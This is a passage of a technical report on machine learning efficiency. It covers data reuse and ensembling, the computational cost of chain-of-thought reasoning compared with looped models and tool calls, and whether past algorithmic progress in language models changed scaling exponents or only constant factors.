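Here p is the information exponent. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that using the same examples twice can have a similar effect. The first step changes the weights in a way that depends on each example's label. When the same example is used again, its label interacts with that change, so the second step can depend on the label's square and other transformations of it. When each example was a list of 5,000 numbers and each batch had 15,000 examples, two steps on the same batch found part of the answer for z³ − 3z. The network learned nothing when every step used a fresh batch, even though it saw more examples.

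Repetition didn't help with z⁴ − 6z² + 3, which has the same value at z and −z. In such cases, no transformation of the label reveals which way the weights point, and a fixed number of steps isn't enough to break the symmetry. According to earlier work described in *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), changing the error measure can also overcome a high information exponent, without repetition.

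Other single-index problems remain hard after every such change. Damian and colleagues define a generative exponent, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. When it is above 2, their lower bound on the number of examples that two broad families of efficient algorithms need is higher than d, the number that is enough to determine the answer. They also construct smooth functions with arbitrarily high generative exponents. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) adds that heavy noise can create large gaps of this kind even in problems that otherwise look easy.

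The theory therefore shows that a small change to gradient descent can make the amount of data it needs grow more slowly. But language models probably can't gain much from transforming labels. Their label is the next token, drawn from a fixed list, and training already measures correlations with each token separately. The correlation with any function of the label is a combination of these. The large gains apply to numerical labels, where squared error ignores part of the information.

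### Whether natural data looks like these puzzles

Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks such as language processing and writing programs contain something like a parity. It is probably uncommon. Partial knowledge doesn't help with the parity puzzle, but a model that knows only the previous word can predict the next one far better than chance. Language models also improve fairly steadily with more computing, whereas a model given only hidden parities would learn nothing for most of its training.

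Parities are also hard partly because the puzzle's bits are perfectly balanced and independent. If each bit were 1 in 60% of examples, each of the six secret positions would have a slight correlation with the label, which a learner could detect from roughly 10 million examples. At 80%, about 400 examples would be enough. These numbers barely depend on how many irrelevant bits there are, so the n^k growth is gone (arithmetic). Words, pixels and sounds are far from balanced or independent, which usually gives gradient descent some early signal to follow.

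Some useful tasks resemble the puzzle. The last digit of a checksum depends on every earlier digit, and one wrong condition can reverse the output of a program. Training only on the final answers to long logical problems may give a model no signal when its method is half correct. These tasks could matter more for reasoning than their share of the training text suggests. However, a computer can often solve them with an exact procedure, so the model may not need to learn them from examples.

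### Getting more from limited text

Recent experiments measure how much more a network can learn from a fixed amount of real text when computing is plentiful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Developers can repeat the text, but *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 result that this was almost as good as new data only for up to four epochs, or passes through the same text, after which the gains quickly shrank.

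Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens. With standard settings, models that had too many weights or trained for too many epochs did worse on new text because they memorised their training data. The researchers corrected this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different patterns from the same text, so the average predicts better than any one model.

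The saving is how many times more text the standard recipe would need to match a result. It was 2.09 for one model with 1.4 billion weights and 3.75 for five such models together. The headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. Most of the gain from adding models comes from the first few, because the error that ensembling can still remove is inversely proportional to the number of models. Eight models therefore get about seven-eighths of the benefit.

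Generating each token with eight models takes eight times as much computation as using one, but much of the extra computation is avoidable. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained one new model on that text and the original data. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the improvement from ensembling.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, used much more repetition, training a model with 1.8 billion weights on 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate during a run and saved a model at each low point, which gave them many ensemble members without training each one from scratch. Each later model learned from the predictions of the one before it. They used a small set of held-out text to decide how much each model counted in the final average.

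| Method | Epochs in total | Data saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight separately trained models | 256 | about 10 |
| q0 | 256 | about 12 |
| q0, longer training | 960 | about 12.9 |

Ordinary ensembling already provided most of the saving. Mandal and colleagues measured all three figures against a different baseline from the one Kim and colleagues used, so the factor of 12.9 doesn't mean q0 is 2.5 times better than the earlier method. q0 did need less computing for a given result, matching the eight separate models after about 56 epochs instead of 256. On three simple tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning, the saving for the longest run averaged a factor of about 16.

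Kim and colleagues also tried adding mathematical skill to an existing model. They trained Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion weights, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies together averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained in the standard way on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold data saving. However, better settings and repeating the data had already raised a single model's score on the smaller set from 30.6% to 35.8%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get the better settings, so the saving would probably be smaller if it were well tuned.

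### A constant factor so far

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the saving grows with the amount of text. They repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a scaling law to each method. The exponents were nearly identical, between 0.23 and 0.24, as were the estimated errors with unlimited data. On this evidence, the improvement is a constant factor of about five in data. With these exponents, that would cut the part of the error that more data can remove by about a third. The fits cover only an eightfold range and rest on several layers of extrapolation, so a small difference in the exponents could have gone undetected.

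A constant factor of this size would still leave most of the data gap between people and language models. The 100 million tokens in the q0 experiment are close to the number of words a person might hear by early adulthood. A 12.9-fold reduction in the data needed makes them equivalent to about 1.3 billion tokens, while leading models train on tens of trillions. The estimated 200,000-fold gap would shrink to about 15,000-fold (arithmetic).

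These methods also save data by using more computing. The longest q0 run processed 96 billion tokens, counting repetitions, to match the effect of about 1.3 billion tokens of text. If the baseline reads each token once with a model of the same size, q0 used about 74 times as much computing to cut the data needed by a factor of 12.9 (arithmetic). This is worthwhile for a developer who has run out of text in a valuable field, such as medicine, or in a rarely written language, but it would make training much slower for a developer who still has plenty of new text.

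## Whether writing out steps is a costly way to compute

After training, a transformer runs the same layers in the same order for every token, however hard the question is. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers provide, the model can write intermediate results as text and read them back, which researchers call chain of thought. This works, but every token the model writes requires another pass through it.

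### What one pass can compute

Complexity class has its textbook meaning here. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass of a transformer can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits whose gates each check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length n, but the depth (the longest chain of gates) must stay the same for every n. The proof assumes that numbers inside the model have about log n bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers that answer without written steps inside TC⁰.

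Suppose somebody repeatedly picks two of five cups and swaps them, and the task is to give the order of all five after n swaps. Theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for every n, though nobody has proved it. They believe the same about checking whether a set of facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C", leads to a contradiction. Each conclusion may depend on the one before, so the chain of conclusions can be as long as the list of rules.

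The limit may hardly matter for the cups at ordinary sizes. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a number of layers proportional to log n is enough for problems of this kind. A model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds. A million swaps take about 20 rounds, so if each round took four layers (an invented figure), 80 layers would be enough. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that their bound applies only to large enough inputs. The rules are harder because nobody knows a general way to shorten such chains.

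### What written steps add

With written steps, the model can record the order of the cups after every swap and continue from there. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that the benefit depends on how many steps the model may write. For an input of length n, about log n steps add little, and about n steps are enough to track the cups through any number of swaps. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

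The results so far do not establish how many tokens a given program requires. Earlier proofs had the transformer imitate a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape to reach a distant cell, so an ordinary program of t steps could take about t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct method. The transformer writes each change to memory as an address and a value, and uses attention to find the latest entry for an address.

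This takes about t × log² t tokens for a program of t steps. Ignoring constant factors, that works out to roughly 400 tokens per step for a million-step program, or 20 if the program never multiplies or divides. Any method that writes out 20-bit numbers in a fixed alphabet needs about 20 tokens for each, so the growth rate can't improve much. However, these proofs use hand-designed weights and simplified attention, and training may not find anything as efficient.

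### The computation in a long multiplication

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by long multiplication takes 400 single-digit products, plus the additions. Suppose a model that uses 10¹¹ weights per token writes 500 tokens to do this. At 2 FLOP per weight, that takes 10¹⁴ FLOP. An ordinary program might need 1,000 simple operations, so the model would perform about 100 billion times as many operations.

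Most of this overhead is constant, since the model uses all 10¹¹ weights for each token whether the numbers have 20 digits or 2,000. Attention adds overhead that grows with the number of tokens, since writing T tokens takes about T²/2 comparisons. The table assumes 55 layers of width 12,288, which have about 10¹¹ weights, and the same number of tokens per digit product throughout (arithmetic).

| Digits in each number | Tokens written | FLOP in weight matrices | FLOP in attention | Total FLOP per digit product |
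| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 500 | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 200 | 50,000 | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3.3 × 10¹¹ |
| 2,000 | 5 million | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 8.7 × 10¹² |

The overhead in the last column rises only 35-fold while the number of digit products rises 10,000-fold, so it is not purely constant, but it grows slowly. Most of the rise comes after the text passes about 150,000 tokens, where attention requires more computation than the weight matrices. For the short calculations that people usually ask for, the constant factor is a far larger problem than the growth.

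Real models write much more than the 500 tokens in the example. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models multiplied very poorly without reasoning, and that reasoning models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, or 10 to 60 times as many. The paper argues for representing each number as a single token, which would shorten the text.

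Multiplication belongs to TC⁰, so it isn't inherently sequential, and a suitable model could in principle do it in one pass at any given length. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) describes a way to train models to work without writing out the steps, tested on numbers of up to nine digits. Some written reasoning may therefore make up for what training failed to teach the model to do internally. But written reasoning can't always be shortened. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) that some problems a transformer can solve in about n^1.01 steps can't be solved by any transformer limited to about n steps.

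### Discarding finished steps

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained models to mark where a piece of working begins and where its result is, so that software can delete the working and keep the result. If a calculation takes T steps but never needs more than S items in memory at once, the model still writes about T tokens, but its context stays at about S. The attention term then grows as T × S instead of T².

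They tested this on logic puzzles that ask, for example, whether some value of A makes a formula true for every value of B. With ten such variables, the longest text the model had to keep fell from 151,661 tokens to 649, which would reduce the attention computation more than 100-fold (arithmetic). Accuracy was 100%, compared with 73% for a model that kept all its steps and 66% for one that wrote none. The computation in the weight matrices stayed about the same, because the model still had to write every step.

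*Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) keeps the record but makes it faster to search. Each token reads only the most recent earlier token whose key exactly matches its query. A program can find that token with one table lookup, however long the text is. Finding the most similar key, as ordinary attention does, is much harder. Brösamle proves that an ordinary computer can run such a model with the same amount of work for every token, and also proves a result like that of Li and colleagues for this kind of attention. Together, these results mean that a model can carry out a program in written steps, with the total work growing at nearly the same rate as the program's own. The remaining overhead comes mainly from the number of weights.

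This method lowers quality. Brösamle trained language models with up to 834 million weights, and the larger ones predicted text only about as well as ordinary transformers half their size. They recalled details over longer distances than Gated DeltaNet models did, but less well than ordinary transformers. The work of training still grew with the square of the text length.

### Thinking in loops

Looped models pass their internal numbers through the same layers several times instead of writing out steps. Xu and Sato (2025) showed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that the number of written steps a problem needs depends on the total size of the calculation, while the number of loops depends on its depth. For the 1,024 swaps, a model would write 1,024 steps or run about 10 loops. But each loop processes the whole sequence again, so the loops take about 10 ×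 1,024 token passes, ten times as many as the written steps. Looping makes the chain of operations about 100 times shorter but increases the total work, which is worthwhile on a GPU that would otherwise be partly idle. An advantage of written steps is that the model can choose tokens at random, which lets it estimate quantities that are too hard to count exactly.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that a looped model of about 3 billion weights matched one that wrote out its steps, and that the looped model's thinking phase was 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. Training used the correct written steps as targets for the internal ones, so the method depends on having good examples of written reasoning.

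Looping also increases the computation needed for training. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that a model trained with four loops uses about four times the computation, so a looped model with 2.6 billion weights should be compared with an ordinary one with about 10.4 billion. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software stores separate keys and values for every loop, so memory use rises too. Both are reasons to doubt comparisons that match only the number of weights.

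### Learned tree search

Byrnes, who expects AGI to need a different learning algorithm, has made a related argument about methods that a network has to invent for itself. Another participant in an online discussion had said that the slowdown need not be large, because designers can choose a network whose operations suit the hardware and let it learn to use them. Byrnes doubted that this would work well. He imagined that nobody had ever thought of tree search, the method by which a chess program tries a move, considers the replies, and goes back to try another. A network would then have to invent tree search during training and carry it out with its own operations. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time and has a fixed-size memory, would have to keep track of a position, play out part of an imaginary game, and then return and update its estimates. It could probably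 do this only by imitating a general-purpose computer, which Byrnes guessed would be less efficient by orders of magnitude. He made the same argument about learning from a large store of past games.

The other participant had also suggested asking the question formally, and Byrnes agreed that somebody could investigate it in more detail. Li and colleagues' result partly answers it, since transformers with written steps need only modestly more steps than an ordinary program. Byrnes's objection is therefore weaker for transformers than for LSTMs when it comes to growth rate, but it still looks right about constant factors. The logic puzzles in *PENCIL* had 1,024 possible settings of their ten variables, and the full record averaged about 150 tokens per setting. Even a model with only 10 million weights would spend about 3 billion FLOP on each setting (arithmetic), while an ordinary program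 could check it in perhaps a few hundred operations. Yang and colleagues also trained the model on records of a search algorithm they had written themselves, so it didn't have to invent the search.

The overhead is much smaller when each step of the search needs a large network anyway. AlphaGo Zero used an ordinary search program that called a network to judge positions. A language model the same size as that network, writing out the search at 150 tokens per position, would use about 150 times as much computation as the program did, instead of many millions of times as much. Byrnes anticipated the objection that nobody would use a plain LSTM. He answered that developers would design something better, and his point was that progress would come from people improving the learning algorithm in this way.

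### Calling an ordinary program

A model doesn't have to carry out tree search or multiplication itself if it can write a program and have a computer run it. To multiply two 2,000-digit numbers, it might write 100 tokens of code, copy out their 4,000 digits and then repeat the 4,000-digit answer. At one digit per token, this takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 20,000 times less than writing out the multiplication (arithmetic). The number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of digits instead of its square, so tool use improves both the constant and the growth rate. It works on existing hardware and developers already use it widely, so much of the sudden gain one might expect from fixing written arithmetic has already happened.

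In *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, Tzamos (2026) objects that this leaves the ability outside the model. His team at the company Percepta built an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple programming language, into a transformer's weights. The transformer runs a program by writing a record of its execution, using at most five tokens per instruction. With ordinary attention, each step would take longer as the record grew, so the team limited the keys and queries in each attention head to two numbers each. When a head looks up the entry stored under index i, the score for index j is 2ij − j². This equals i² − (i − j)², so it is highest when j = i. Since the keys are points on a plane, a geometric search can find the highest-scoring key in about log t steps after t tokens, without scoring them all.

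Percepta says its system runs at over 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. At that speed, it wrote at most about 5.4 million tokens, and an ordinary processor could run as many instructions directly in a few milliseconds. The model in the published code is tiny, with about 64,000 weights in its layers, so each instruction takes up to about 600,000 floating-point operations. That is far less computation than a model using 10¹¹ weights per token would need, but it is still a very inefficient way to run a program that one could simply call. The method would be more useful if it let training combine exact calculation with learned judgement, which Percepta proposes but hasn't demonstrated at scale.

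Neither approach helps when no program for the task is known. A model that can describe a procedure exactly can usually write code for it, so the remaining tasks mostly require a judgement at each step, such as choosing which idea for a proof to pursue. The constant overhead isn't all waste in these tasks, because the model may need much of what its weights contain to make the judgement. Discarding finished steps and writing fewer of them can still save computation. But if Byrnes is right that the missing piece is a learning algorithm nobody can yet describe, the model has no program for it to call.

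## Whether past advances changed the growth rate or only the constant

Language models have already gone through one large change of learning method, when the transformer replaced the LSTM after 2017. Several groups have measured how much training compute this change and many smaller ones saved. Only a saving that grew with the amount of compute would suggest that the growth rate changed.

### Comparing two scaling laws

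The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the older method's training compute must exceed the newer one's to reach the same performance. Suppose the older method's error falls as aC^−α, where C is training compute, and the newer method's as bC^−β. Error here means only the part that a better model could remove, since no model can predict every next word with certainty. If the older method uses C, the newer one needs an amount C′ such that bC′^−β = aC^−α. Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives:

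gain = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

When α and β are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is constant. When β is larger, the gain grows with compute. When β is smaller, the gain shrinks as compute grows, and the new method eventually does worse than the old one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. These values imply that the gain grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so a millionfold increase in C makes the gain about 48 times larger. If C is the transformer's compute instead, the gain grows as C^0.39. A quoted gain is therefore hard to interpret without the compute budget and the model it applies to.

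### Measurements from published models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the FLOP needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in deep learning. By 2019 that count had fallen 44-fold. The most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much arithmetic per pass. Efficiency doubled every 16 months at this level of accuracy and every 17 months at a higher one. The rate of progress hardly depended on the target, so the advances seem to have changed the constant rather than the growth rate.

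Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found a much stronger dependence on the target accuracy. They estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, for 84% every 5.4 months, and for 88% every 0.67 months. Newer methods with steeper scaling laws would produce this pattern. But 88% was close to the best any network could do at the time, so the last estimate is probably based on very few networks.

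*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for text. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each weight and each word of training data became more useful at a steady rate each year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that rate would amount to a 22,000-fold gain. However, Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold between actual models, and they warned that some innovations might help only at large scale.

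They also tested whether the exponents had changed. A version of their formula in which all progress came from changing exponents predicted the performance of held-out models about as badly as one with no progress, so they concluded that any change in the exponents was negligible. But a version with separate exponents for transformers, plus steady yearly progress, predicted almost as well as their preferred one. Later models were also usually larger, which makes it hard to tell progress over time from a gain that grows with compute.

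Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that companies choose how much data to use partly according to how good their algorithms are, which can be another source of bias. If companies with better algorithms use less data because they need less, extra data looks less useful than it is, and the fitted formula attributes some of its effect to the passage of time. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data, the bias runs the other way.

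Controlled experiments give an exponent of about 0.37 for training data, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If the higher exponent is right, their rate of progress would be about nine times too high, and the 22,000-fold gain would work out to only about threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of model sizes in their data. Still, the total depends so heavily on one exponent that it is a poor basis for deciding whether growth rates have changed.

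Agreement between published rates doesn't help much either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three popular estimates, with halving times of six to eight months, measure different things, since two concern training and the third concerns running finished models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from a common measure of capability, had too few starting models of different sizes to test whether progress depends on scale.

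### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested this more directly by training models with the old and new methods. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million weights, in which they removed or replaced one component and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling numbers before each step of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
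| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the 2017 version | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer kind of unit, instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

The gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the move from LSTM to transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the modern transformer's measured gain over an LSTM was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

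They then included rough figures from other research for changes they hadn't tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. The total at this scale was still about 76, far below 22,000.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether differences in the exponents could explain the missing factor. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and "retro" transformers at a range of sizes. The retro transformers lacked four improvements made since 2017. Their exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformers' 0.093, so the four improvements seem to give nearly the same gain at every scale. If the small difference were real, though, it would roughly double that gain as compute grew to 2023 budgets (arithmetic).

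The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 was clearly lower. At a weak target, where a model gives the correct next token an average probability of about 1 in 200, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a stricter target of about 1 in 80, it needed 29 times less (the probabilities are calculated from the error targets). Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77-fold.

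Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that the transformer was a "compute-dependent" advance, one that helps mainly at large scale. They estimated its gain from translation results in the original 2017 paper. The smaller transformer used about 23 times less compute than the rival model it matched, and the larger one about 52 times less. This is consistent with a gain that grows with scale, but the larger transformer's rival was an ensemble, which uses a lot of compute to improve accuracy.

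| Source | Comparison | Transformer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, against a system from three years earlier | 61 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, against a system from one year earlier | 9 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Translation, against the best alternatives in 2017 | 20 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, across about 230 models | 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7) |
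| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, small models | 7.9 to 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated to 2017 budgets | 77 |

Gundlach and colleagues say that 77 is slightly above the 60 that Ho and colleagues found, but Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2. The 60 probably comes from Hernandez and Brown's translation result, which Ho and colleagues quote. The row most relevant to the 2018 commenter's question about sudden jumps is the ninefold gain over a system only a year old, which is large for one year but well short of 100.

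Sanderson and colleagues also trained small models to test their distinction. The advances they classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse than the baseline, but the gap closed as the models grew. A laboratory that tests ideas only on small models could easily reject such an advance.

### Choosing the right amount of data

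The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training data, and it required no new architecture. Scaling laws published in 2020 by an OpenAI team under Jared Kaplan led developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

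Assuming the Chinchilla law is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. Their formula gives almost no waste at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴ (the first and last figures are calculated from the formula). The gain from switching to Chinchilla grows with the budget because Kaplan's advice gets worse. Developers can correct this mistake only once, and nobody knows how closely they had followed Kaplan's advice in practice.

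With both changes included, the extrapolated gain between 2012 and 2023 comes to 3,360.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

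Gundlach and colleagues say this leaves a factor of only 6.5 between their total and the earlier 22,000. But their total covers eleven years, while the earlier one covers nine. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000, which leaves a factor of about 28 unexplained (this report's calculation).

### Progress relative to which model?

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute and changes nothing else. Its method appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, while it stays exactly twice as efficient as a dense transformer. Both calculations are correct, but only the second describes what the company gained from new ideas.

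Much of the apparent progress since 2017 could therefore come from one idea whose benefit grew as compute budgets rose. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise an AI's capabilities only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, further research on algorithms would eventually stop improving capabilities.

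The zero in this example depends on Gundlach and colleagues' assumption, based on earlier research, that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold gain over dense transformers. Tian and colleagues found that the gain rose with the training budget. If they are right, progress relative to dense transformers has not been flat, and the move from LSTMs to transformers was not the last architectural change whose benefit depended on scale.

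### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million weights and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated much further, because the gain is defined by the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained on that budget. With a gain of about 1,300 from the two scale-dependent changes, the LSTM would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 100 million times the largest LSTM run (arithmetic). If LSTMs had the 2023 budget instead, transformers could match them with about 220 times less compute.

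When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of their paper, quoted in the forum comment *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, gave 6,930, about twice the current figure. Most of the gain still depended on scale under all of these changes, but the total is only a rough guess.

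The LSTMs may also have been a weak baseline. They had a single layer at every size, whereas the transformers gained layers as they grew wider. About 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million weights were in the table that represents its vocabulary (arithmetic), so making an LSTM larger mostly meant making this table larger. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested, but much larger ones might still have benefited from more layers. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs.

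Some evidence supports a real difference, however. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which transformers also had a steeper scaling law than LSTMs. Their own experiments used texts only 128 tokens long, and transformers may do relatively better with longer ones, so the experiments could either overstate or understate the difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats them as conclusive proof that progress has favoured large scales. The models were too small to prove that, but the transformer's gain seems more likely to grow with scale than to stay constant.

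### Optimisers

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, seems to have reduced compute by a constant factor. SGD needed 1.67 times as much compute as AdamW in the ablations, and Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same scaling exponents when they trained transformers of several sizes with each. The SGD runs were less stable, and the comparison depends heavily on settings. SGD had long seemed much worse for transformers, until other researchers found that small batches and high momentum, which carries over more of each previous step, removed most of the difference.

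A better optimiser's advantage could also shrink as training compute grows. In an invented example, a new optimiser cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and 1.2 at 10²¹. If the factor kept falling at the same proportional rate, the saving would disappear at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the budget of a leading model. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) notes that an optimiser called Muon has begun to replace AdamW. A speed-up measured at one small size is weak evidence of what Muon would save a leading developer. Tests at several sizes, with both optimisers carefully tuned, would be much more informative.

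### Better data instead of better algorithms

All of these measurements may count gains from better training text as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two, because a model that learns more from each word may have a better algorithm or better training text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that data has been the larger influence, though it reports signs that new architectures and optimisers are starting to matter more.

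Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models using combinations of the two. They scored the results on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because models trained on different collections can't be compared fairly by their prediction error on one of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, and switching the model recipe gave 3.7.

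These gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would come to a factor of 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years.

Patel and Han's result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. Their oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, which had the largest effect in the other study. A gain of 3.7 from six years of later improvements fits the modest ablation results. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so they could not have detected a gain from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows that most of the progress might come from data quality, and that much of the measured gain might come from a handful of changes that work better at scale.

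It is less clear whether better data changes the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the data largely determines the exponent, and a 2022 result that careful selection of examples can make error fall exponentially instead of as a power law. They report that, in practice, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Patel and Han suspect that the advantage of clean text may shrink with scale. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model needs more than a large one does. Strict selection also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times.

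They also warn against dismissing the work on models. Many changes to architecture and software kept training stable on larger clusters or made longer texts practical to process, and a comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures almost none of that benefit. If a method fails completely above a certain size, the compute-equivalent gain of its replacement is undefined there, because no amount of compute would make the old method match the new one.

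### A steeper scaling law is not a lower complexity class

If target error counts as the size of the problem, the transformer seems to have improved a growth rate. Halving the removable error would take about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer, calculated from their respective exponents of 0.067 and 0.093. This is the closest match in the measured history of language models to what the 2018 commenter described.

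However, a transformer's work grows faster with the length of the text than an LSTM's, which grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. As Sanderson and colleagues explain, an LSTM has to process the tokens one after another, while a transformer can process them all at once during training, which suits a GPU far better. Choosing algorithms only by their number of steps would have ruled out the transformer, but developers accepted the extra arithmetic on long texts and got a model that learned more from each unit of compute.

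The exponent of a scaling law also depends on the data, unlike the running time of merge sort, which takes about n log n steps to sort any list of n items. For transformers, Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093, another team using the same tokenizer and slightly different text found 0.092 to 0.106, and the Chinchilla team, with a different tokenizer and different text, found 0.154. The difference between 0.093 and 0.154 is more than twice the difference between the exponents of the LSTM and the transformer. Exponents can therefore be used to compare two methods only when both learn from the same data, and even then the fitted curves could bend beyond the range of the experiments.

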